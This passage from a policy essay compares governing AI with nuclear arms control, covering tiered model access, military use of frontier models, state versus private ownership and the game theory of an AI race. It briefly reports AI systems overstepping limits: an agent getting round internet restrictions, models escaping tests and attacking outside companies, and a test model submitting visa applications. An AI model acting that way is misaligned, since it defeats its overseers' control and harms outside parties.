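AI is also becoming highly integrated across civilian and military uses, so closer inspection risks exposing sensitive information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares large computing clusters with missile silos and with biotechnology. A cluster is visible because it is a big industrial plant that uses a lot of power, but the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who examined its work closely enough to tell these apart could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing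 power and how a leading company trains its models.

These facts support Vaynman and Volpe's prediction about AI. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they add that AI could make civilian and military versions of *other* technologies harder to tell apart. An uncrewed warship needs no cabins or life support, so a cargo vessel with AI navigation and hidden missile launchers could pass for an ordinary merchant ship. They also expect AI to let some civilian systems, such as drone networks, be converted to military use in hours rather than months.

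### Whether restrictions can draw the line

A developer can try to separate civilian from military uses by restricting what customers may do. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable with tighter restrictions and Claude Mythos with looser ones. In the joint system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos without its protections could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI uses a similar system for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, while a small group of testers can use the full capability. OpenAI plans to widen that group and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

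Tiers like these can keep a powerful tool away from most criminals while letting approved defenders use it. They also suit the problem described above, because a developer can ask who a customer is and whether it owns the software. Hickey likewise sees the rules on who may use a product as one place where civilian and military use can still be separated.

Fable's restrictions do much less to reassure a rival state. An enrichment limit works between states because an inspector can check the uranium. Fable's restrictions are software and rules that Anthropic controls, and a foreign observer outside the data centre could not tell whether the machines were running Fable or Mythos. The restrictions on paying customers also do not bind Anthropic or a government to which it gives special access. Switching a customer from Fable to Mythos takes a change of permissions, whereas turning reactor fuel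 into bomb material takes months of work in a plant.

The US government did not treat the restrictions as enough to separate civilian from military systems either, since its June 2026 export control covered Fable as well as Mythos. The separation also disappears if someone copies the weights and removes the restrictions.

Vaynman and Volpe propose that governments and companies deliberately make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. They suggest that the leading AI states and developers form a "cartel" that would require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on separate hardware or use isolated networks. The cartel would supply military AI and security guarantees only to states that followed its rules. Companies might join to win government contracts, keep access to markets or get public help with compliance. The American chemical industry, for example, supported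 the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

A watermark would identify only the systems that a state was willing to declare as military, because a state that wanted to cheat could leave it off and claim that the system was civilian. Separate hardware is more promising, because buildings and chips are harder to hide. Vaynman and Volpe point to missiles and space rockets, which became distinguishable through decisions that governments made for other reasons. Those decisions suited both users, since the military wanted missiles that could survive an attack and the space agencies wanted rockets that could lift heavy loads. But an army that wants the best AI has an incentive not to separate, because the best model is often a commercial one and giving it up would mean falling behind.

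Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their cartel scheme requires any secret lead to be short and the gains from cheating to be small. If a few months' advantage in AI research could be decisive, the states the cartel most needed would also have the most to gain from concealment. A modest form of separation seems more achievable for ordinary military software, where rivals soon catch up.

### What an abstainer gives up

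The lack of a line between civilian and military AGI also means that a country gives up more by abstaining. A country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep nuclear power, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty other members promised to help with it. Even a country that gives up both can replace the electricity with gas, wind or solar power. Nuclear plants produce about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and Germany remains an industrial power after closing its last reactors in 2023.

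Nuclear power still has considerable economic value. The world's reactors generate about 2,700 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American industrial price that Holdren uses, that electricity is worth about $270 billion, though part of this price pays for the grid. Two of the leading AI companies together earn less. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. By sales alone, giving up nuclear power would still be the larger sacrifice.

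The economic case for AI rests on growth and on how many industries may come to depend on it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was only about $20 billion at the end of 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Most of that money is for data centres and equipment. The spending reflects the companies' expectations of what AI will earn, which may be wrong.

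Adoption is rising too, though less sharply. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier.

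The measured benefits are smaller than these figures might suggest. McKinsey found that only 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as the year before. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI tools increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code faster helps less if people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users for it.

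A government could reasonably conclude from this that it would lose little today by pausing adoption of the newest models. Promising never to adopt them would be harder, because the gains may come slowly, as they did with electricity, and a country that waits may also miss the experience that makes the technology useful. How much it loses depends on what it gives up. A country that doesn't train its own frontier models can still rent someone else's, much as a country without centrifuges can buy reactor fuel, and open-weight models let it continue even if the supplier cuts it off. But any model it uses for business will also have some military value, so a rival cannot take its civilian use as proof of restraint.

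## Weapons kept unused and systems in constant use

A nuclear warhead can serve its main purpose, deterrence, while in storage, so a country can refrain from using it without losing that benefit. An AI model is useful to its owner only when it is running. This difference affects what governments can reasonably ask each other to give up.

### Value without firing

Suppose an attacker expects to gain 10 by seizing a province and to lose 1,000 if the defender retaliates with nuclear weapons. Attacking is a bad bet once the attacker puts the chance of retaliation above 1 per cent. The defender benefits from that calculation every day without using up any warheads.

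In *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) feared that Iran might acquire a few nuclear warheads. He thought they would be too valuable to waste on killing people, because Iran could hold them in reserve to make the United States or Russia hesitate to attack. In his view, states had used nuclear weapons successfully for sixty years, but only "for influence".

Fear of retaliation does not fully explain why nuclear weapons have gone unused. The United States did not use them in Vietnam, nor the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, though neither enemy had any. Schelling credits a tradition that grew stronger with each year of non-use. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, wanted to break down what he called the "false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. By 1964 Lyndon Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear use, as if those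 years were an investment that a single bomb would destroy. Both superpowers also spent heavily on conventional forces in Europe that would have been useless in a nuclear war. Schelling counts this as arms control, although Soviet officials denied that a war there could stay non-nuclear.

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, makes the stronger claim that there is a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, whatever their size or target. Even one small bomb used at sea would break it. The taboo allows states to own nuclear weapons and prepare to use them, so it can exist alongside deterrence. Tannenwald argues that the great powers did not create it for their own convenience, since protest movements, the United Nations and non-nuclear states promoted it while the American government resisted.

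### How strong the taboo is

If the taboo were as strong as this suggests, ordinary people should reject a nuclear strike even when it would work better than a conventional one. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this on the American public. Respondents read a fictional news report about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria that the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional missiles. The report gave the nuclear strike a 90 per cent chance of success and said both options would kill the same number of civilians. The conventional strike's chance of success varied randomly between respondents.

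| Chance of success, nuclear | Chance of success, conventional | Respondents who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About a fifth |
| 90% | 70% | Nearly two-fifths |
| 90% | 45% | About half |

Most people avoided nuclear weapons when they offered no advantage, so some aversion exists. But a large minority changed their minds for a gain of 20 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a taboo. Those who still objected mostly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies. That concern is closer to Schelling's tradition than to Tannenwald's moral prohibition.

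Later surveys had similar results. Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, reports that between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents in the United States and India supported nuclear use in hypothetical cases, and that support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the attack. The targets had no nuclear weapons, so respondents did not have to consider retaliation.

These experiments show that a president who ordered a nuclear strike might not face much public outrage at home. They are weaker evidence about the people who would make the decision, who know more about the consequences and have to answer to allies. Tannenwald's evidence comes largely from how leaders and institutions talk and behave. The comparison with AI does not depend on the taboo's strength, because states went on getting value from nuclear weapons without using them, whether conscience, precedent or fear held them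 back.

### Threats as a form of use

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, rejected the idea that nuclear weapons have gone unused since Nagasaki. In *Introduction to Protest and Survive* (1981), he wrote that American presidents had repeatedly used them as a robber uses a gun pointed at someone's head. He listed 12 examples, including Eisenhower's secret threats against China in 1953, the Berlin and Cuban crises, and Nixon's warnings to North Vietnam. He made the comparison again in *An Ordinary Insanity* (2026), a documentary filmed a year before his death, saying that "the best use of the gun" is to get your way without pulling the trigger.

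Ellsberg claimed only that presidents believed the nuclear part of each threat had worked, not that it decided the outcome. He also noted that nearly all the apparent successes came while American nuclear superiority amounted to a monopoly. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40 and a far larger bomber force. He left Truman's story of a nuclear ultimatum over Iran in 1946 off his list because no other evidence supports it.

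He was right that "non-use" is a misleading name for this. But the threat works entirely through the opponent's beliefs. The first example on his list is the B-29 bombers that Truman sent to Europe during the Berlin blockade of 1948. Officials described them as capable of carrying atomic bombs, but nobody had modified them to do so. A government could conceivably frighten a rival with an AI model it never ran, but it would have to run the model to translate a contract or repair a program.

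### What running copies are worth

Each hour of inference can produce work that the owner can use or sell. Developers also learn from the model's use where it fails and can train the next one on those cases, while users learn which jobs to give it. A state that kept its best model unused would lose that work and what people learn from using the model.

So a country's strength in AI depends on how many copies it can run as well as on the best model it owns. A simple measure is:

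capacity = copies × speed × hours

The hypothetical model described earlier, with 100 billion weights, took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A cluster that did this in 90 days performed about 7.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Running the model takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so the same cluster could in principle produce 3.9 million tokens a second, enough to run about 77,000 copies at once at 50 tokens a second each. Chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them, so 20,000 copies is a safer guess.

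If 20,000 copies of an AI system each work five times as fast as a skilled person and never stop, they do 2.4 million person-hours of work a day (20,000 × 5 × 24), as much as 300,000 people working eight-hour days. This is the arithmetic behind Amodei's picture of a country of geniuses in a data centre.

More copies can compensate for a weaker model, but only on work the weaker model can do at all. In the table below, country A has the better model and country B has ten times as many copies.

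| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Person-hours attempted per day | 240,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Success rate on routine work | 90% | 60% |
| Useful routine work, person-hours | 216,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Success rate on a hard problem | 20% | 0% |
| Useful work on the hard problem, person-hours | 48,000 | 0 |

B does nearly seven times as much routine work, while only A makes any progress on the hard problem. If the hard problem is finding a way into a well-defended network, A's advantage may matter more.

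The formula also holds only if the copies can split up the work. Twenty thousand copies can read 20,000 reports at once, but they cannot simultaneously run experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. People may have to check the results too. If each person-hour of work took five minutes to check, B would need 25,000 full-time reviewers.

Warheads have no equivalent of this measure. A state with 200 of them does not become stronger by running them for longer hours.

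### Frontier models in military service

Armed forces have started to use frontier models routinely, as companies do. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), and the military used the company's model Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* summarises a Washington Post report in which two sources said that most American military units had come to use Claude every day. The units used it through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data and helps officers choose targets.

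The largest documented case is the American air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Senior officials said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped to choose the weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Claude's tasks included intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026).

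Claude should not be credited with the tenfold increase. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude is one component of a much larger targeting system, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that the American military began bringing AI into this work nearly a decade ago. The scale and pace in Iran looked new, but the Pentagon has not published enough to show how much of that was due to a frontier model, to older software or to the number of aircraft available.

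These events also give a rough test of how hard it is to stop using an AI system. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use its products for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to accept those limits and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label the company challenged in court, according to the Brennan Center. Hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, Central Command used it in the attack on Iran. The Soufan Center (2026) expected Central Command to keep using it during a six-month phase-out.

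Much of that difficulty came from switching suppliers, since the Pentagon planned to replace Claude with another company's model. Giving up frontier models altogether would be harder, because staff would have to do the models' work themselves or leave it undone. By contrast, a nuclear state that takes some of its warheads off alert can usually keep its deterrent.

### Norms against particular uses

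For the same reason, the world can't establish a general norm against using AI like the one against using nuclear weapons. Schelling describes how the nuclear norm excluded even benign uses. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts rejected the idea without discussion, because even good nuclear explosions would accustom the world to nuclear explosions. They could do without the proposal because there were other ways to make electricity. By the same logic, a taboo on AI would have to cover medical diagnosis and customer service, which people already rely on.

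Narrower norms are possible. States have long observed limits on particular ways of fighting, and Schelling notes that armies in Europe had gas in the Second World War but did not use it against each other. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That limit is fairly clear, and neither government loses much by keeping to it.

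Anthropic's two limits are harder to turn into international norms. Many systems fall between a weapon that a person aims and one that chooses its own targets. In these systems, an officer approves a machine's suggestion, perhaps after only a few seconds. A state could move along that range without visibly crossing a line, since an outsider who saw a missile land would not know how carefully anyone had checked the target.

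Tannenwald's history gives some reason for patience, because the nuclear line was not obvious at first either, and campaigners had to defend it when smaller bombs blurred it. Her account also suggests that support can start without the most powerful governments. The dispute over Claude, though, was between an American company and its own government. It fits the argument in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first.

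### Accidents in storage and in service

A system in constant use can fail at any time. If one in every million person-hours of work goes seriously wrong, the 20,000 copies in the example above would produce two or three serious failures a day. Developers can lower that rate by limiting what a model may do without approval, but the remaining risk grows with the amount of work. Testing also creates risk. Some of the AI agents that broke into outside companies' systems in 2026 did so while their developers were testing them.

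Military use makes each mistake more serious. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. Klare cites a New York Times report that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding does not establish whether Maven or Claude had any part in choosing the target.

Nuclear weapons are dangerous even when nobody fires them. In 1979, American warning screens showed a coordinated Soviet attack because someone had loaded a simulated attack into the live system. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw signs of five incoming American missiles and reported a false alarm, although he privately thought the chances that the attack was real were about even. *An Ordinary Insanity* describes both incidents and says that a congressional investigation found hundreds of less serious false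 alarms.

Ellsberg blamed the 400 American land-based missiles in particular for the risk of accidental war. Because an enemy could destroy them in their silos, a president who received a warning might have only minutes to decide whether to launch them. He wanted to scrap them and rely on submarines, which would let a president wait out a false alarm. A nuclear state can therefore reduce its exposure to accidents a good deal and still deter an attack, whereas an AI operator that runs its systems for fewer hours loses useful work in proportion.

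### Capabilities worth hiding

Some AI capabilities do gain value from being held back, especially those used for cyberattacks. A secret flaw in a rival's software is useful until the rival learns of it, and using the flaw is likely to reveal it. Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, relied on several unrepaired flaws in Windows. Microsoft fixed those flaws after researchers exposed the program in 2010. A state whose model had found a way into an enemy's power grid might well save it for a war.

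A stockpile of software exploits does not keep as well as a warhead. The enemy may replace the vulnerable software or find the flaw itself, and better models make discovery more likely. Even if the state held its attacks in reserve, it would have to keep its own model running to check that the old exploits still worked and to find new ones.

An unused capability can also be valuable because a rival fears it. A government that suspects an opponent could black out its cities may act more cautiously in a crisis, whether or not the suspicion is correct. This is the kind of influence Schelling had in mind, and AI could provide it without an attack. But fear may also lead the rival to speed up its own programme.

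A developer that withholds its strongest model from the public may still use it heavily inside the company, as Anthropic's employees did with their best internal model. The developer continues to gain work and experience from the model, even though outsiders see no product on sale.

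## Private developers and state arsenals

An AI developer decides for itself whether to keep its best model inside the company. No company has had that choice with a nuclear weapon, because governments have owned every nuclear weapon. But companies did much of the engineering for the bomb, so AI differs in who owns the product, who buys it and who has authority over it.

### How the American state came to own the bomb

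By the end of 1945 the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build the bomb, had cost about $1.9 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. It employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which made the uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took about 4 per cent.

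Private companies ran the big plants. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and operated the Hanford reactors for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and a subsidiary of Union Carbide operated an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge. DuPont's engineers also made design decisions of their own, such as leaving room for about a third more fuel than the physicists' design required. When the first large Hanford reactor started up in September 1944, it shut down within a day because xenon-135, a by-product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons. The extra fuel kept the reaction going.

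But DuPont could not sell plutonium to anyone else or decide how much to make. The government owned the plants, took everything they produced and decided what to do with it.

Congress made this arrangement permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissile material in the country and nearly all the plants that could produce it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about making weapons or fissile material was secret as soon as it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone, unless the commission released it. Ordinary government information, by contrast, becomes secret only when an official classifies it.

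Congress ended part of this monopoly by letting companies own reactors under licence from 1954 and nuclear fuel from 1964, and private utilities now own most American nuclear power stations. Contractors still run the weapons laboratories and factories, but the government owns the weapons. Anyone who wants to treat AI "like nuclear technology" could therefore follow either of two American precedents, state ownership for weapons or licensed private ownership for power.

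### Private money and a world market

In 1942 nobody had a commercial reason to build a plutonium plant, so the government had to pay for one. AI developers have investors, and customers all over the world. At today's prices, the Manhattan Project cost less than three weeks' worth of the $725 billion that four big technology companies planned to invest in 2026. It is fairer to compare costs as a share of the economy. The project cost nearly 1 per cent of one year's American output. That share would now be about $270 billion, still much less than the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

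The government is also a minor customer. Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract of 2025 came to about 0.3 per cent of the company's annualised revenue a year later. DuPont had no other buyer for plutonium, whereas Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms and go to court. The company now answers to more private owners, because it listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to the blogger Zvi in *AI #195*.

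### Who decides on a release

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons compares this with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, whose individual decisions to release a model could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks the comparison helps show the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority. Some members of Congress have proposed limiting it for first use, and several other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

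Gibbons points out that a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when people use it maliciously. That delay gives a developer time to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw one after publishing the weights.

A chief executive's authority over a model is also less exclusive than a president's over nuclear weapons. The president can prevent an American launch by refusing to order it, but when a company holds back a model, a competitor may still release something similar. A chief executive can be overruled inside the company as well. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, then reinstated him within five days after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

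Giving the president sole authority to use nuclear weapons was a choice that the physics of the bomb did not require. The July 1945 order let the air force drop further bombs on Japan as soon as they were ready, and Truman reserved the decision for himself only after Nagasaki. Congress could likewise decide who must approve the release of an AI model, but for now companies mostly decide for themselves.

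In 2026, private developers halted or delayed some of their own AI work. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped further work on its most capable models in September after an agent got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

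The companies presented these steps as their own decisions, although public and political pressure was growing, and they could reverse them. By 19 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has since agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. This gives outsiders a better view of such decisions but no power to make them. The June export control on Anthropic's models showed that the government can override a developer, but the government was intervening in a particular case, whereas every nuclear launch requires a president's approval.

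### Public ownership on the nuclear model

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, argued in August 2026 that governments should own AI as they own nuclear weapons. His article, *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, starts from the fears of the people who build AI. It cites Amodei's comparison with nuclear material, and notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had just discovered that their models had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies. Yet each developer keeps going because it expects a less careful rival to take its place if it stops, and governments fear the same of other countries. Daalder concludes that companies cannot escape such a race by regulating themselves. He suggests that the European Union should buy Anthropic, an idea he admits sounds outlandish.

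He notes that medicines must pass years of trials before drug companies may sell them, but private companies still own the medicines. Private companies also own most American reactors. Among these cases, the state insists on owning only nuclear weapons, and it gives up little by doing so because they have no civilian customers. A government that owned the frontier models would have to run a worldwide business serving banks, hospitals and programmers, or shut it down.

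State ownership kept nuclear weapons off the market, which was an achievement, but it did not keep their numbers down. The American stockpile reached 31,000 warheads.

A European purchase of Anthropic would also face practical problems. Daalder cites estimates that a sale of the company's shares could raise $1 trillion or more, while the EU's yearly budget is about €190 billion. The US government would probably block the sale of a company whose models it already subjects to export controls. Key employees could resign, as OpenAI's nearly did. Every other developer would also continue its own AI work.

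One of two readers who replied below the essay argues that nuclear control depended on fissile material and visible plants, and that AI has no such chokepoint. He would rather governments used their existing power over the owners by freezing their bank accounts and shareholdings. This might frighten an owner into obedience, but officials would still need to know what to demand and whether the company had complied. The other reader doubts that selling Anthropic to the EU would solve anything and wants a framework that centres on the United States and China. His objection is more serious for Daalder, who blames competition between companies and countries, because that competition would continue after one company moved into public ownership.

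### What Washington can do now

The American government has considerable power over AI developers without owning them. It can buy from a company or exclude it, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. On 5 June 2026, Trump issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable and accountable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). Informal pressure may reach further. In *AI #196*, Zvi writes that Trump intervened in November to reinstate the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia after the stock market fell, though this is one blogger's brief account.

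Taking over a developer would probably require an act of Congress, as public ownership of fissile material did in 1946. Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so.

The Trump administration has not tried to take that kind of control. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that on 29 September 2026 six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord committing them to internal controls, an external auditor and a supervisory committee of the board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but no court can enforce it.

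A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, named with his preferred term for AI and led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates policy and is not a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that, under its charter, the force must review AI risks and recommend improvements under the government's existing powers.

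The Super Intelligence Force first met on 15 October 2026 and has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting incidents and put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of a reporting system. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the country's fissile material when it began work in 1947, the force began by asking for information.

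The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. It coordinates investigations and prosecutions of people who misuse AI, and it will advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecuting crimes after they happen gives the government no say over which models a company trains.

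### Companies and the state in China

Private companies also build China's leading models. A hedge fund founded DeepSeek, and Alibaba is a listed company with foreign shareholders. But the Chinese state has more ways to direct these companies. Since 2023 developers have had to submit generative AI services to a security assessment and register them before offering them to the Chinese public. State funds invest in some developers. Regulators can also act abruptly against a large company. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them.

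American politicians often describe the Chinese developers as instruments of state policy. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Beijing deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries depend on China, and that state policy and capital support this effort. The committee also found that American companies adopt these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. A developer that trails the leaders could give its weights away to win such users without any instruction from Beijing. Government support and commercial motives can coexist, so the popularity of the models is weak evidence of a state plan.

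A treaty limiting AI training would require governments to restrict companies, whereas nuclear arms control treaties limited weapons that the governments themselves owned. Beijing could probably make its companies obey such a limit through the powers it already uses. Washington would need new legislation, which its companies could challenge in court.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed giving the state a much larger role through "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, but added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what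 most people call superintelligence.

The commission proposed long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill a programme's orders before others. The plan shares the Manhattan Project's urgency and use of contractors, but not government ownership, the project's most distinctive legal feature. Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that programme uses government data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research, not to build AGI.

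Supporters of a crash programme argue that the first country to build such a system might gain a lasting military advantage. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that countries that exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the balance of power. Supporters can add that a government could guard the system better than a start-up, merge the efforts of competing American companies, and use some of their combined lead for safety work. Elected officials would also have a say in decisions that executives now make.

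### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises behind the race to build superintelligence but argue that these premises make racing a mistake. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about their own survival. For the advantage to be decisive, the system must improve too fast for others to catch up and be able to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent.

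A rival that expected this would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the system was ready. The racing state could avoid that danger if the rival did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely to work for a project so large. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

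If the state finishes first without a war, it would have a system more powerful than any army, and one that gained its power too quickly for anyone to test ways of controlling it. Even if its operators could control it, they would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over other states, which could end the liberal democracy the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example gives each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer should get 2 and the other 0. (Their printed table has these last two figures the wrong way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case and contradict their text.)

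Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if:

10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9

A state would need to be only about 11 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, as the table shows. In every row, each side gets 10 if both hold back, and a side that races alone gets 2.

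| If both race | If you hold back and the rival races | Confidence you need in the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 1 | −100 | 93% |
| −95 | −100 | 38% |

The middle row represents the view that a state could survive a race but not losing it. Katzke and Futerman's own premise supports the −100, since they treat being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome for a state. Their reply amounts to the bottom row, where racing is nearly as bad as losing. So the disagreement is largely about how dangerous a shared race would be. They acknowledge that a state could rationally go ahead if it saw a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that its rival would otherwise build one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

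Private developers create a further problem for this argument, because the model treats each country as a single player that chooses whether to race. Truman could have ordered an end to the American bomb programme. If the US government rejected a crash AI programme, American companies would still train larger models for their customers, so the Chinese government might not believe that the United States was holding back. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI because it would need the very largest data centres. But companies already build data centres on that scale for commercial models, so observers could not identify a superintelligence project by size alone.

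### What the proposal borrows from the bomb

The case for racing depends on a sudden threshold, which Katzke and Futerman say superintelligence would have to share with nuclear weapons. AI progress has been mostly gradual so far, though research that accelerates itself could change that.

The Manhattan Project also had a definite end. Its scientists knew what a bomb had to do, and the test of July 1945 showed that they had succeeded. There is no agreed test for AGI, so Congress could not easily tell when an AGI programme had finished or whether it had failed.

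Public money achieved so much in the 1940s because no industry existed to do the work. A state AGI programme would start with an industry that already spends more than the Manhattan Project did. A DX rating, the highest priority for US defence contracts, would move chips and engineers within that industry, which might speed up the chosen project but would add little to the total at first. Secrecy would also be harder, because rival countries would already be watching when the programme began. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its workers, but spies still passed its secrets to Moscow.

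Some of the supporters' arguments do not depend on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Governments have good reasons to protect valuable models from theft and to give the public a say in dangerous releases, whether or not progress has a threshold. Security standards and licensing could serve both purposes while companies kept ownership.

State ownership of AGI would also carry a domestic risk that state ownership of the bomb did not. A president could use an AGI system to monitor citizens, draft propaganda and replace officials who refuse an unlawful order, none of which a warhead can do. A government that owned AGI would therefore need stronger checks on its own leaders than the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provided.

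## Copying, theft and leaks of model weights

A company or state that owns a frontier model has to stop others from copying it. The makers of the bomb had the same worry, but a country that stole their design still had to produce its own fissile material, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product.

| What the spy takes | What a bomb programme still needs | What an AI programme still needs |
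|---|---|---|
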